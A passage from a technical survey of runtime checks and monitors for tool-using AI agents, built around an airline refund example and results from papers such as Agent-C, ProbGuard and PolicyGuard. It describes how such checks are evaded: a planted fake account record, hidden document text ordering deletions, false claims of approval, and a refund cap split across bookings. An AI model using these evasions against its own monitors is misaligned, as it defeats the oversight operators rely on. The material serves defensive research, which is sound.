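The square means "at every moment" and the diamond means "at some moment in the past", here the last thirty minutes. To check this formula, a monitor only needs to store which bookings callers have verified in the last thirty minutes. On each lookup, it reports a violation if the booking isn't on that list. The logic cannot add up an unlimited number of refunds without an extra operator for sums, so R2 needs either that operator or a total from elsewhere. Like the other languages, the logic also cannot be used to judge what a sentence means.

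Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested rules in this logic with an existing monitor, MonPoly. They replayed recorded runs and counted how often a rule fired, without blocking anything or running an agent. Each of their five general rules required some form of approval before a risky action, such as deleting data or sending money. On AgentDojo, the rules fired on 70% of 1,931 successful attacks, but also on 29% of 123 harmless runs. On STAC, a collection of 483 attacks built from steps that each look harmless, they fired on 72%. Two independent monitors flagged the same STAC cases, so the software almost certainly applied the rules correctly.

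The rate on harmless runs is high because the user in the AgentDojo recordings speaks only once, at the start, and cannot approve anything later. A rule that requires approval before a payment therefore fires on every payment, and a list of risky tool names could do the same. In 52.5% of 1,980 simulated customer-service runs from another benchmark, τ-bench, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. An airline's customer-service calls should look more like these. Because of the missing timestamps, the researchers also had to write their own logs to show that the same data export passes twelve hours after consent and fails after 48 hours.

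The logic did better when a rule could use data from earlier in the run. One rule fired only on payments to someone who had never appeared in the account's records. In the banking tasks, it reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79% to 70%. The researchers then attacked the rule by planting one line, formatted like an account record, that named the attacker as a known payee. With that line in place, the rule missed 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. They fixed this by accepting a payee only from the result of a lookup the agent itself had made. The planted line then had no effect, and the other figures stayed the same. R1 needs the same precaution. Its check should accept a "match" only as the direct result of a `verify_caller` call, not because the word appears in a booking's notes.

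### What a score of 100% measures

Kamath and colleagues report that agents running Agent-C followed the rules in 100% of tasks, with every model they tried. They used τ-bench, in which a language model plays a customer and the agent has a written policy to follow. There were 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and the researchers added 17 adversarial tasks in each domain, in which the customer wants something that the policy forbids. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a judge that reads the policy in English. The retail results, in percent, were:

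| Model and check | Followed the rules | Followed the rules and completed the task | Harm in adversarial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no check | 37.7 | 25.5 | 13.7 |
| with DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 19.6 |
| with AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 2.0 |
| with Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no check | 93.0 | 76.5 | 29.4 |
| with Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5, no check | 91.9 | 71.0 | 3.9 |
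| with Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 0 |

The middle column is the most informative because τ-bench has its own test of whether the agent completed the task. It shows that the rules helped the agents complete their tasks. Agent-C's advantage over AgentSpec is harder to interpret. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and an AgentSpec condition can be any Python function, so more thorough rules might have narrowed the gap. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C, at 38.7% against 35.8%.

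Agent-C provably refuses every call that would break its rules, so its 100% score confirms that the software works as designed. But the score is relative to the rules as the researchers wrote them, and these can differ from the policy. For example, the paper's retail policy says that a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The rule tests whether the payment method is the original one or whether its name contains the text "gift_card". The paper calls this a faithful translation, but the rule doesn't require the card to exist or to belong to the customer. Unless the refund tool checks that itself, a refund to a stranger's gift card would count as conforming.

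The second example errs the other way, by being too strict. The policy lets customers identify themselves by email address, or by name and postcode. The rule printed in the paper accepts only an email address, so on its own it would turn away a customer who had correctly given her name and postcode.

A third weakness is that some rules rely on the model to record events correctly. Some actions need the customer's explicit agreement, so the researchers added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which the model calls and whose only effect is to record that agreement in the trace. If the model misunderstands the customer and records an agreement she never gave, the rule is satisfied and the action goes ahead. `verify_caller` is safer because code produces its result.

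### From a policy document to rules

Most companies already have their rules in a policy document for employees. Someone must decide what each sentence implies for each tool, and language models increasingly produce the first draft. Progent and Sapien have a model draft a new policy for each request, assuming the user is honest. This is reasonable for a personal assistant, where the danger comes from a malicious email and the user's own request defines what is allowed. It would be a mistake on the airline's phone line, where a caller who asks for a $500 refund would get a policy that permits it. The airline can use the same policy languages, but it has to write the policy in advance and keep it fixed whatever the caller says.

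Dantas and colleagues cite the best-known benchmark of how well models translate, in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Models usually get the syntax right, so a rule can compile without errors and still mean the wrong thing. The percentages may not apply to refund rules, because writing one is a different task from describing a planning problem.

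Results for agent rules are better but uneven. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 draft AgentSpec rules. Its rules for the code agent caught 87% of the risky cases o1 had not seen. For the household robot, the paper reports a recall of 71%, meaning the rules missed 29% of the unsafe cases. The paper also gives a figure of 95.56%, in one place as the precision of those rules and in another as the share of risky cases they caught, but only the first is compatible with the recall. The rules for the self-driving system prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

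Human programmers also make the kinds of mistakes that o1 made. Its rules for protecting sensitive configuration files covered the files in its examples but not similar ones. Its rule against pouring liquids where this would be unsafe banned all pouring, which also stopped the robot from watering plants. Its rule for a law limiting speed in fog and rain applied only in the fast lane.

Tiffany and colleagues found similar faults in Sapien's generated policies. One policy restricted which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not who the new recipient could be. Another misspelled a parameter's name, so the real parameter had no limit. Comparing the policy with the tool's definition would catch that mistake automatically. Other policies were too strict. For example, one required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". Loosely written policies accounted for 16% of the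 attacks that got past Sapien on Toolathlon, but only 2% on AgentDojo.

The most encouraging result comes from Kamath and colleagues, who had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into rules for Agent-C. With these rules, a small model reached the same 100% conformance and 42% task completion as with the handwritten rules. The generated rules differed from the handwritten ones and tended to include unnecessary checks. This was a single test in one domain with ordinary customers, so it gives little evidence about whether the generated rules would have stopped a dishonest customer.

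Human review helps, but there is little evidence of how much. When a person checked Progent's initial policy and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so reviewing them would not take long. However, the reviewer judged short lists of permissions for simple errands, which is much easier than checking a long policy document against pages of logic. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that writing Progent policies by hand remains error-prone, even with tools that check their types and look for overlapping conditions.

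Experts also make simple mistakes. Kekatos and colleagues identified approvals by searching tool names for words such as "ack", short for "acknowledge". Those letters also appear in "Slack", the chat service in one of AgentDojo's sets of tasks, so ordinary chat tools counted as approvals. This bug and a similar one lowered the detection rate from 70% to 62%. The researchers found the mistake only when they validated their results.

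Another option is to have a model write the guard as ordinary code and then prove, before deployment, that the code meets a formal specification. *VeriGuard* (2025) takes this approach, a form of verified code generation. For R2, the specification might require that the guard never return "allow" when the day's total plus the new refund exceeds $200. Unlike testing, a proof covers every combination of amounts, so it would rule out bugs such as mishandling a refund of exactly $200. ShieldAgent also prepares its policies before deployment. Tiffany and colleagues group it with systems that derive fixed policies ahead of time from a domain's rules. Fixed policies suit an airline, whose refund cap doesn't depend on what a caller asks for.

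A proof shows only that code meets its specification, and someone still has to write the specification. If the same model drafts both from the same sentence and misreads it, the two will agree and the proof will succeed even though both are wrong. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on the specification, which is usually shorter than the code.

### A refund split over two bookings

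Suppose the airline's accounts department wants to match each refund to a ticket, so the airline adds a booking number to the refund tool, which becomes `issue_refund(customer, booking, amount)`. The programmer who writes the function for the day's total finds that the payment records are now filed by booking, and looks the total up that way. The new rule is:

```
state(refunded_today(booking)) + amount <= 200
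```

Customer 4471 flew out on one booking and home on another. She asks for a $180 refund on the first. The function returns 0, and 0 + 180 is below 200, so the check allows the refund. She then asks for $180 on the second booking. The function returns 0 again, so the check allows that refund too. She has now received $360 in one day, although R2 permits only $200.

The check returned the correct verdict for the rule each time, and a solver would find no violation in the trace. A proof of the guard code would also succeed if its specification used the same function, and the agent's conformance score would be 100%. Writing the rule in another of the five languages wouldn't help, because it would still depend on the same total.

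*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a test on 48 cases in which an agent's plan drifts from its authorised task through steps that can each look permissible. Each case was paired with a harmless counterpart. One check read the full history of actions and blocked every sequence forbidden in its model. It still let 11 of the harmful cases run to completion, because the violation lay in facts outside that history, such as which resources the agent was using or whether its information was out of date. The paper's own mechanism, which received those facts, blocked all 48 harmful cases and completed all 48 harmless ones. It works only in small domains where a trusted person has already approved a structured version of the task, so it does not itself translate the task from English.

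The airline's best defence is to derive its tests from the sentence in the policy, preferably written by someone who has not seen the rule translated from it. For "At most $200 per customer per day", the tests should include a customer with two bookings, a customer with two customer numbers because she once booked as a guest, and a customer who calls twice in one day. Another should cover a customer who receives $200 at 11 p.m. and another $200 at 1 a.m., which is allowed if "day" means a calendar day but a violation if it means 24 hours. The policy doesn't specify which, so the person or model translating it has to ask the airline.

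Kamath and colleagues assume that nothing else changes the company's records while Agent-C is checking a call. If the customer and her husband phone at the same moment about the same account, both checks may read a total of zero before either refund is recorded, and each will allow a $180 refund. This can happen even if the total correctly covers all the customer's refunds that day. Zhu and Wang check each action again at the moment it takes effect, with no gap in which another action could intervene. For R2, the payment system itself should therefore add the new refund to the day's total, compare the sum with $200 and record the refund in one indivisible step.

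## Which rules can be enforced before the fact

A check beside the payment system can enforce R2 exactly, stopping every refund that breaks the cap and no others. No check of this kind can do the same for the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because a missing confirmation could still arrive later, so a violation never becomes final.

### Good and bad prefixes

Suppose the airline refunds a customer $120 and then, on the same day, another $90. The second refund breaks R2, and nothing the agent does later can fix that. This trace is a bad prefix, the beginning of a run that no continuation can make compliant. A good prefix has at least one compliant continuation. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it begins with a bad prefix. Even a rule about the order of greetings could be a safety property, because the term has nothing to do with danger.

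All four of the airline's rules are safety properties. Once the agent has disclosed a booking to a stranger, claimed a refund that never happened or given medical advice, the violation is complete. R3 and R4 are hard to enforce because a check may misjudge what a sentence means. The theorems below assume that the check always judges the meaning correctly.

The confirmation rule is different because every trace is a good prefix. If the agent has made a payment but not yet confirmed it, the confirmation may still come in the next step or a thousand steps later. A run in which it never comes breaks the rule, but not at any particular step.

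*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) defines two requirements for a monitor. A monitor is sound if the actions that take effect always obey the rule, whatever the program attempts, and transparent if it preserves every run that already obeys the rule. A useful check has to meet both requirements.

### What stopping an action can achieve

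Schneider proved that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has access only to the steps taken so far, and the program might halt at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a violation on the chance that a later step will repair it. In one of his examples, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the provider from doing anything except delivering that service, but it can't make the provider deliver, because the provider can stop.

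Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because an overlong wait is a definite event, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program. Similarly, if an airline wants every caller answered within five seconds, a check can detect the silence, but blocking actions won't produce an answer.

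Ray extends the theory to checks that block one action and let the agent carry on, where actions contain data such as names and amounts. His theorem covers any rule that permits at least one run. A check can be both sound and transparent for such a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the check can compute whether a trace is a good prefix. (His main version concerns a particular kind of automaton with stored values and counters, which has to recognise the good prefixes.)

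One half of the proof is to construct a check that records the actions that have taken effect. When the model proposes another action, the check blocks it if adding it to the record would produce a bad prefix. No bad prefix ever takes effect, so the check is sound. It is also transparent, because every prefix of a compliant run is good and the check therefore never interferes with such a run.

For the other half, suppose a sound and transparent check exists for a rule that isn't a safety property. Then some endless run breaks the rule without ever containing a bad prefix. Suppose the check receives this run one action at a time. At every step, the actions so far, including the one just proposed, are also the beginning of some compliant run. Because the check is transparent, it must allow the proposed action in the compliant run, and it must allow it here too because its input so far is the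 same. It therefore allows the whole run, which breaks the rule, so the check isn't sound, contradicting the assumption.

The printed proof has a gap at this last step. Ray defines soundness as never letting a bad prefix take effect, but this run has no bad prefix. Under that definition, a check that allows everything would be sound for the confirmation rule. The argument works if soundness instead requires the whole run to obey the rule, as it does for Ligatti and colleagues.

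The proof also shows that the check must be able to recognise good prefixes, because anyone could feed it a trace and see whether it lets every action through. Letting the check replace actions as well as block them doesn't add any enforceable rules, and neither does letting it decide at random.

### R2 with one counter per customer and day

One of Ray's examples is a daily cap on transfers, and R2 works the same way. The check keeps a counter for each customer that starts at zero each day. It allows a refund if the counter plus the refund amount is at most $200, and then adds the amount to the counter.

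| Proposed refund | Counter before | Sum | Verdict | Counter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 4471, Monday, $120 | 0 | 120 | allow | 120 |
| Customer 4471, Monday, $90 | 120 | 210 | block | 120 |
| Customer 3096, Monday, $90 | 0 | 90 | allow | 90 |
| Customer 4471, Monday, $80 | 120 | 200 | allow | 200 |
| Customer 4471, Tuesday, $90 | 0 | 90 | allow | 90 |

A daily limit uses a separate counter for each day, so no counter has to go down. The day has to come from the trusted clock, because an agent that could choose the day could give itself a fresh limit whenever it liked.

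### Holding a payment back

With the confirmation rule, the check has to allow or block the payment before it can be determined whether a confirmation will follow. If the check allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the money has gone and the run breaks the rule. If it blocks the payment, it may disrupt a run that would have complied, because the agent might have confirmed the payment in the next step. Replacing the payment doesn't help, because a different action would also disrupt a compliant run, and an equivalent payment would lead back to the same choice.

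Edit automata avoid this choice by delaying the decision. An edit automaton can suppress an action, let the program continue as if the action had happened, and insert it later. It would hold the payment until the agent sent the confirmation, then release both in order. It would never release the payment if the agent didn't send the confirmation.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that this technique works for what they call renewal properties, as long as doing nothing complies and code can decide whether a finite trace complies. An endless run obeys a renewal property exactly when it keeps reaching points at which everything so far complies. At each of these points, the automaton can release the actions it is holding. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are many rules under which a transaction is invalid halfway through but valid once complete.

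Ray treats the confirmation rule as a renewal property, which is correct if one confirmation covers all earlier payments. It is incorrect if each payment needs its own confirmation, because the agent could always make the next payment before confirming the previous one. Every payment would eventually be confirmed, but after the first payment there would always be one outstanding, so the automaton would never reach a point where it could release everything. Ligatti and colleagues give a matching counterexample in which a program keeps opening new resources before closing old ones.

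Limited memory also restricts which rules can be enforced. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) cites a proof that edit automata with a finite number of states can enforce a rule only if some finite-state machine recognises it and every loop in that machine passes through a compliant state. Even the simpler confirmation rule fails this test, because an agent could keep paying without ever confirming. The list of held payments would then grow forever, so a real system would have to cap it.

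Pretending that a held action has taken effect is the more serious problem for a phone agent. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. Similarly, a caller can't answer a question that the check is still holding back. If the harness reported to the model that a held refund had gone through, the model might tell the caller so, which would break R3.

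Holding actions back works better for changes to a computer's own files than for network requests. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each of an agent's commands in a disposable layer over the file system. The system uses system calls to determine what the command did, then commits or discards the file changes. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential list of servers over it, and uploads the report again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, although the commands are identical, because the copy made the report confidential. The system also holds outgoing network requests, but a program waiting for a reply can't finish until its request goes out, so Tether has to allow or block each request based on what the command has done so far.

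On two collections of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack whose actions it could trace and raised false alarms on 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. These results exclude attacks that go through things it doesn't trace, such as databases, and attacks that are harmful only because of what some text means.

### Rewriting a rule so that a check can enforce it

The airline can usually avoid the confirmation problem by changing the rule or the tools. It could require a notice to the customer before each payment, which is a rule about order like R1. It could also replace the two tools with one whose code makes the payment and sends the confirmation.

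A third option is to let the check send the confirmation itself. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) labels each kind of event by whether the enforcing software can observe, suppress or cause it. The GDPR, a European privacy law, includes duties to act as well as prohibitions. Software can enforce a duty to erase someone's data, for example, if the database lets it carry out the erasure.

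Suppose the airline's rule requires a confirmation within one minute, and the check has its own clock and can send messages. It can wait until the minute is almost up and send the confirmation only if the agent hasn't. If the rule has no deadline, a check that waits for the agent may wait forever, but confirming immediately will interfere with agents that were about to do so themselves.

Hublet and colleagues use a tool, WhyEnf, that takes these labels and tests whether a rule belongs to a class it can enforce. The labels must match the real system. Marking "send confirmation" as something the check can cause doesn't help if the check has no access to the messaging service.

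### Can the rules ever fire?

A rule that can never fire, for example because a programmer misspelled the name of a tool, looks the same in the logs as a rule that nobody has broken. It would be useful to have a program that checks before deployment whether a rule set can ever block anything.

Ray shows that if the rule language is rich enough, no program can tell for every rule set whether it will ever block an action. Two counters are enough, if rules can increase them, decrease them and test them for zero. A simple machine with two such counters can perform any computation, and no procedure can tell for every such machine whether it will eventually halt. Ray converts each machine into a rule set that executes one instruction per agent action and blocks an action when the machine halts. A program that could always tell whether a rule set will ever block an action could therefore tell whether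 the machine will ever halt, which is impossible.

These rules are still easy to enforce, since the check only has to execute the next instruction. But it is impossible to predict, before deployment, everything the rules might do.

The analysis becomes possible again if counters only increase and each test compares one counter, plus any proposed amount, with a fixed number. Each customer's counters must also be independent of other customers' counters. R2 meets these conditions. If refunds are in whole dollars, the analysis needs to distinguish only 202 values of a counter, 0 to 200 and "over 200", because a counter above the cap never comes back down. It also needs to consider only one customer, because any run that triggers the rule for that customer still triggers it if all other customers' refunds are removed. The memory required grows at most polynomially with the size of the rule set,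 but the analysis may take a very long time.

This fragment covers many of the rules a company would want, such as identity checks before access, spending caps, daily quotas, and a ban on sending anything after a user withdraws permission. It doesn't cover a rule that the airline must never refund a customer more than she has paid. The total refunded and the total paid can only increase, but the rule compares them, and their difference can go down as well as up. A language that allows such comparisons freely has the full power of the two-counter machines.

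Someone designing a rule language should therefore build in per-customer totals, fixed limits and conditions on the order of actions, and make programmers mark anything more complicated as an exception. AgentSpec and Sapien both accept arbitrary Python functions as conditions, so no tool can analyse every rule they allow. The airline may still want a rule comparing refunds with payments, and a check can enforce it, but the developers can't count on a tool being able to analyse it.

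Undecidability rules out a method that succeeds for every policy, but a policy's author may still be able to prove things about a particular one. Sistla and colleagues write Tether's policies in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. A policy's author can prove, for instance, that the agent never gains network access after reading a sensitive file, however long it runs.

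### When every remaining move is bad

Ray's theorem assumes that blocking an action is always harmless. That is roughly true when the action is a refund, but not when a car is already heading for a cliff. Rules can also create situations where every option breaks one of them. Suppose the airline adds a rule that the agent must pay every promised refund before the call ends, and the agent then promises a caller $250. Neither rule has been broken yet, but paying would break R2, and hanging up without paying would break the new rule.

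The trace still has one compliant continuation, in which the agent pays $200 now, keeps the caller on the line past midnight, and pays the remaining $50 from the next day's limit. One compliant continuation, however unlikely, is enough to make the trace a good prefix, so a check that follows the theory exactly would allow the promise.

Dantas and colleagues describe a broader gap between making each action safe and making a whole task safe, and they find that no current system bridges it reliably at scale. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) try to narrow this gap by estimating how likely the agent is to stay safe, given its current situation. In their running example, a household robot is cooking dinner when someone asks it to fetch a package. The robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. It is allowed to leave, and it breaks the rule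 only if it stays away longer than that.

An expert first chooses a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination is a state. ProbGuard then records runs of the agent and counts how often it moves from one state to another. In the published example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and it moved from there to the state with the stove on 31 times (16.85%). To avoid treating a rare move as impossible, the system can add one to the count of every move the expert considers possible. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one.

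The probability of staying safe follows from these transition probabilities. With invented figures, suppose that a robot in the kitchen with the stove on switches it off 70% of the time and leaves 30% of the time. Once away, it returns in time 80% of the time and stays too long 20% of the time. If switching off the stove ends the danger, the probabilities of staying safe from the kitchen (*k*) and from outside it (*a*) satisfy:

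*k* = 0.7 + 0.3*a*  
*a* = 0.8*k*

These give *k* ≈ 0.92 and *a* ≈ 0.74. If ProbGuard intervenes whenever the probability falls below 0.9, it does nothing while the robot is in the kitchen and acts as soon as the robot leaves, long before the ten minutes are up. ProbGuard can stop the agent, or add a warning to the model's prompt and let the model choose again.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested both responses on simulated household tasks, with an agent running on the small model gpt-4o-mini:

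| Response | Intervenes below | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping at the strictest threshold almost eliminated unsafe runs, but it also kept the agent from completing most of the tasks it otherwise would have. Warnings balanced safety and task completion much better, with fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping at 0.5.

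The second test used a driving simulator whose software contains no language model. Some traffic laws set deadlines, such as moving off within ten seconds of a green light if the road is clear. ProbGuard converts each deadline into a countdown that enters a "violation" state at zero, which turns the law into a safety property. ProbGuard gave some warning before every violation in all seven scenarios.

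The longest warning cited in the paper's abstract, 38.66 seconds, comes from a threshold of 0.7, at which ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe run. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms, and its longest warning was 15.84 seconds. But in three of the seven scenarios, the warning at 0.3 came less than a second before the violation, and in one of those it came a hundredth of a second before.

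The accuracy of ProbGuard's probabilities depends on its model. A robot that has forgotten the stove twice gets the same forecast as one that never has, unless the expert included past lapses in the state. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate how many runs are needed to put an estimate within ten percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence, assuming the model has the right form. The household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs, and the driving scenarios would need between 185 and 1,016 even for a weaker guarantee. They used 30 per task or scenario, so neither guarantee applies to their results. The recorded runs also predate any intervention, and an agent may behave differently just after a warning.

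Forecasting doesn't make the confirmation rule enforceable either. ProbGuard could estimate how likely a confirmation is after a payment, but it would still stop some payments that the agent was going to confirm and allow some that it wasn't going to confirm. R2 needs no forecast, because the counter gives an exact answer. Even for the $250 promise, it is simpler to forbid any promise larger than what remains of the customer's daily limit. Forecasts are most useful when designers can't identify the dead ends in advance but have plenty of recorded runs to learn from.

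## When a model has to judge the meaning

The results on enforceable rules assumed that the check always understands a sentence correctly. Code can't do that for R4, for example when a draft answers a question about flying after an operation with "Most people are fine by then", so the airline needs a judge for this rule. Every judge makes mistakes, so the airline also has to choose how many misses it will accept to avoid false blocks.

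### One verdict

For R4, the judge would receive the text of the rule, the caller's question, the conversation so far and the draft reply. To check an action, it would receive the proposed tool call instead of the draft. It returns a verdict, usually with a reason.

Google's judge for tool calls, named semantic governance policies, was in preview in November 2026. A company writes its rules in plain English, and Google's gateway intercepts each tool call the agent's model proposes. According to Google Cloud, the judge receives the user's request, the earlier turns, the rules, a list of the available tools and the proposed call. The call must both follow the rules and match what the user asked for. The judge reads the rules as written every time, so nobody has to translate them into code.

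A sample log entry in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* records a call to `process_refund` and the verdict "ALLOW". The one-sentence rationale is that the refund matches the user's request and satisfies a rule about the length of order numbers. If the verdict is "DENY", the call does not go through and the agent receives a denial message.

*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes three verdicts on actions by a finance team's agent. The agent's only rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a document with hidden text telling it to delete some drafts. The judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

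The comparison with the user's request would do little for the airline, because its callers may themselves ask for something forbidden. The written rules can also be weak if they depend on what the user says. In one of Google Cloud's examples, a rule forbids launching a marketing campaign without a manager's approval. The judge first denies the launch, then allows it when the user says a named manager has approved it, although nothing else in the conversation confirms the approval.

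Google warns that verdicts may vary, and recommends a trial period in which the judge logs its verdicts without blocking anything. It also advises companies to write exact limits, since a model handles "$50" better than "reasonable". But code could often enforce an exact limit without error.

Google's judge also evaluates only tool calls, so it can't enforce R4 at all.

Uber has a judge in production that does examine replies. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) gives medical advice from a ride-booking assistant as an example of what the judge should stop. The judge checks both the user's request and the final reply against two plain-language lists, one of topics the agent should handle and one of things it should refuse. On a benchmark the researchers built, it approved 4.7% of the cases it should have rejected, compared with 25.0% for a general-purpose model acting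 as judge. The researchers also remove overlaps between the lists, because conflicting entries make the judge less certain. The airline would need to remove the overlap between "directions to the medical centre" and "medical advice". Unlike Google's judge, Uber's doesn't inspect the actions the agent takes before it replies.

### From a score to a decision

Some judges return a score instead of a verdict. Ray asks each of his judges for a whole number from 0 (clearly compliant) to 100 (clearly a violation), and the check blocks anything at or above a chosen threshold.

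Suppose the airline has labelled nine draft replies by hand, and each has a score (invented for this example). The four that break R4 score 90, 70, 50 ("Most people are fine by then") and 20. The five that comply score 60, 40, 10, 10 and 5. The reply that scores 60 tells a passenger where to find the medical centre.

| Block at or above | Violations missed | Compliant replies blocked |
|---|---|---|
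| 80 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| 65 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| 45 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| 15 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 |

Lowering the threshold can only add blocks, so misses fall or stay the same while false blocks rise or stay the same. Plotting the results at every threshold gives the ROC curve. A common summary is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant item, with ties counting half. Here the violation scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUC is 0.85. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1.

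A cleverer rule for using the scores can't remove the trade-off either. Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics to show that the best possible rule ranks cases by how much more often they occur among violations than among compliant steps, then blocks from the top until few enough violations remain unblocked. Any other rule with the same miss rate and the same information blocks at least as many compliant steps. If the check has identical information about a violation and a compliant reply, no later processing can separate them.

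The airline can therefore improve on the curve only by getting new information, which it can do by using a better judge, giving the judge more to read, or adding a second judge's score. When Ray averaged the scores of three judges, the AUC was .839, compared with .814 for the best of the three, but he didn't test whether the difference could be due to chance.

Google's judge returns only "ALLOW" or "DENY", so a company has no threshold to adjust. If the judge blocks too much, the company has to reword its rules and try again.

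### What the judge has to read

In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested how much reading the conversation helps a judge. They sorted the 43 requirements in a simulated airline's policy and found that 29 depend on the dialogue or on an earlier lookup. One of these requires the agent to list the details of a booking change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The call that changes the booking is the same whether or not the customer said yes.

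The paper expresses the cost of ignoring the history as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that a call complies, given the call and everything before it. A check that receives only the call and estimates this probability has an average squared error of at least

E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + E[Var(*p* | call)]

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history. The second is the extra error from leaving the history out. If half of all identical booking calls follow a "yes" (*p* = 1) and half don't (*p* = 0), the first term is zero. The best estimate from the call alone is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25, and further computation on the call can't improve it.

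PolicyGuard's judge runs before each tool call that changes something, such as booking a flight or sending a compensation certificate. It receives the proposed call, the full policy, the conversation, including earlier tool results, and a checklist for that tool. A model generates the checklist from the policy in advance. The judge marks each item as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. When it blocks a call, it sends the agent one to three sentences explaining what is missing.

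Kang and colleagues used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. On 24 of the 50 tasks the agent should refuse the customer's request, and on the other 26 it should make a change after following the right procedure. The main baselines were an agent with no check and ToolGuard, whose checks are Python code that never reads the dialogue. In each test of PolicyGuard, the judge was the same model as the agent. The table counts the tasks that each agent completed correctly in all four attempts.

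| Agent and check | All 50 tasks | 24 refusals | 26 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, no check | 23 | 18 | 5 |
| with ToolGuard | 26 | 21 | 5 |
| with PolicyGuard | 29 | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no check | 36 | 23 | 13 |
| with ToolGuard | 29 | 24 | 5 |
| with PolicyGuard | 39 | 24 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no check | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| with ToolGuard | 22 | 19 | 3 |
| with PolicyGuard | 30 | 24 | 6 |

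Agents with PolicyGuard refused correctly every time, and did at least as well on the changes as agents without a check. ToolGuard also improved refusals, but it stopped two of the three agents from making changes they should have made. PolicyGuard's improvement is statistically significant when the three models are pooled, but not for every model separately. In each of two other domains, retail and telecom, agents with PolicyGuard got only one more task right out of 114.

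Part of the improvement comes from having a separate judge. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own proposed calls with the same policy and checklist, it completed 25 tasks, compared with 29 when a separate instance judged them.

The most useful experiment withheld the dialogue from a simpler version of the judge, which had the policy but no checklist. With the dialogue, the agent completed 26% of its attempts at the changes. Without it, the agent completed none of its 104 attempts, because the judge could no longer tell a legitimate change from a forbidden one. Correct refusals rose slightly, from 96% to 99%, so a judge can score well on tasks where blocking is right by blocking nearly everything.

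For the same reason, the figures for single calls are hard to interpret. With GPT 5.4, PolicyGuard blocked all 14 calls that the agent proposed on refusal tasks. But it blocked 44% of all 247 calls, so about 95 blocks came on tasks where the agent was supposed to make a change. Some of those were surely correct, because the agent had skipped a step such as asking for confirmation. The labels apply to whole tasks, not single calls, so they don't show how many of these blocks were correct.

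The generated checklist also had errors. Of the policy's 43 requirements, it stated 34 exactly and eight partly, and omitted one. It also listed three free bags instead of four for some customers. Keeping the full policy in the prompt limits the effect of these errors, since the judge can overrule the checklist. When the researchers removed the policy and made every checklist item mandatory, the share of blocked calls rose from 44% to 60%.

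The judge's instructions tell it to trust tool results over what the customer says, a safeguard missing from Google's marketing example. When customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, GPT 5.4 with PolicyGuard refused reliably on 21 of the 24 tasks, compared with 18 without a check. However, PolicyGuard doesn't check promises an agent makes without calling a tool, such as telling a customer she will get a refund.

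### Small error rates over a long call

An agent takes many steps in one phone call, and each gives the judge another chance to miss something. Suppose that a share *q* of the proposed steps break a rule, that the judge misses a share *β* of those, and that the steps are independent. Each step then produces a missed violation with probability *qβ*. The probability that a session of *H* steps contains at least one is

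1 − (1 − *qβ*)<sup>*H*</sup>

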